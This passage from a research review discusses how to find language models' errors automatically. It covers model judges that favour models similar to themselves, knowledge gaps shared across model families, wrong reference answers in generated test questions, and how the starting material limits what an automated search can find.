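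Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's company, and underrated more accurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favor models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, a commercial "decision model". Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed.

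Different models' gaps in knowledge also overlap. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 little-known facts, mostly about Arab culture. It counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers about it were right. For pairs of models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75–91% of the facts unknown to either. For known facts, the overlap was 16–61%.

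Some of that difference is because most of the facts were unknown to every model. But one model's list of unknown facts still predicted another's 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming every fact was unknown. This overlap is a problem for a judge without reference answers, but it could reduce the work of searching, since one model's failures indicate where to test the next.

Stochastic error ascent and ProbeLLM both reduce the problem by checking answers against a reference. However, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges with a reference still give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits, and averaging several judges does not remove an error they share.

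In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judged GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and marked 37.9% of them wrong. Human raters considered about 28% of those rejected answers correct (10.8% of all answers). The judge had often rejected them for not being specific enough. It missed only 3% of the real errors, so people could have corrected most of its mistakes by rechecking the answers it rejected.

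People could also concentrate on ambiguous cases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five model judges disagreed with the human consensus on 4% to 10% of the cases people found clear and on 24% to 48% of those they found uncertain. There were only 21 uncertain cases, but the gap is large.

### Faulty questions and answers

A reference answer helps only if it is correct. In addition to the two searches, *X-Coder* (2026) had people check programming tasks that language models had generated, and *MeditronFO* (2026) did the same for medical training data.

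| Generated material | Source of the answer | Wrong answers or facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions from stochastic error ascent | Given paragraph | None found |
| Questions from ProbeLLM | Reasoning, web search or code | 6.4% |
| 60 medical items | Language model | 10.0% |
| 150 programming tasks | Language model | 12.7% |

The samples are small and the checks differ, but answers seem much more reliable when the generator can copy them from a text than when it has to work them out. Aijaz and colleagues also took their answers from Wikipedia, and an audit of 1,500 found none that contradicted the source. Their automatic grading was less reliable, with estimated error rates of 4.6% to 13.4%, mostly because it rejected correct answers.

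As models improve, faulty reference answers make up a larger share of the reported failures. If 6.4% of ProbeLLM's reference answers are wrong and each one produces a false failure, they account for about 9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's reported failures but 22% of GPT-5.2's.

A comparison of question writers in *ProbeLLM* supports this. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model. The three other models tested also failed more of Llama's questions. *ProbeLLM* concludes that the search works with different writers, but a weaker writer may just make more mistakes in its reference answers. Separate human checks for each writer would have shown whether it did.

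One of Song and colleagues' results raises a similar doubt. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions it had got wrong, this time with the relevant text, and it answered only 28.6% correctly. They conclude that the model relied on its training instead of the text, but ambiguous questions or a fault in the test could also explain the score. Guessing would get 25% right, and such a model can normally find a stated fact in a paragraph easily.

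Five students confirmed that the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions agreed with the source paragraphs, but this check doesn't rule out other correct answers. For example, one question asks at which event a photographer's series appeared, and a series can appear at several events.

Language models can help with the checking, but they miss faults. In *MeditronFO*, a clinician found factual errors in six of the 60 items, and each of two model judges found only three of them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) had better results with 100 school mathematics questions, about 30 of which had faults, mostly in the grading. When OpenAI's o1 flagged a question as invalid, it was right 98% of the time. Nearly all leading models could solve these questions, so judging them was much easier than judging questions at the limit of o1's knowledge would be.

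*KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports an audit of Korean speech tests in which 90.0% of the model-generated items were answerable, compared with 89.7% of those that people had made entirely by hand. Replacing the model with human writers would therefore not have removed the need for checks.

### What the search starts from

The starting material also limits what an automatic search can find. Stochastic error ascent can only find errors about facts in English Wikipedia, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the initial paragraphs affect the result. When they started from random paragraphs instead of the 13 categories, the failures were mainly about subjects such as baseball, soccer, railway projects and music. Those subjects may be real weaknesses, but Wikipedia also has many articles about them, full of dates and names that few users would ask about.

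ProbeLLM can go beyond its original benchmarks by generating questions on new topics, but it only uses questions with a definite, checkable answer, so it would miss confident bad advice about a family dispute. Its questions also come from a language model, which may seldom generate questions on topics that are rare in its training data.

People can bring in material from outside these limits, and they make different mistakes from models. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that programs written by people and by language models failed on different test cases. Pairing one of each improved reliability by factors of about 2, 8 and 15 on three programming problems. The study was about writing programs, not finding errors, but it suggests that a few human contributions could add more than their number implies. The failure reports that Cabrera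 and colleagues collected would be a good place to start. A language model could write variations on each report, and people could check the ones that fail.
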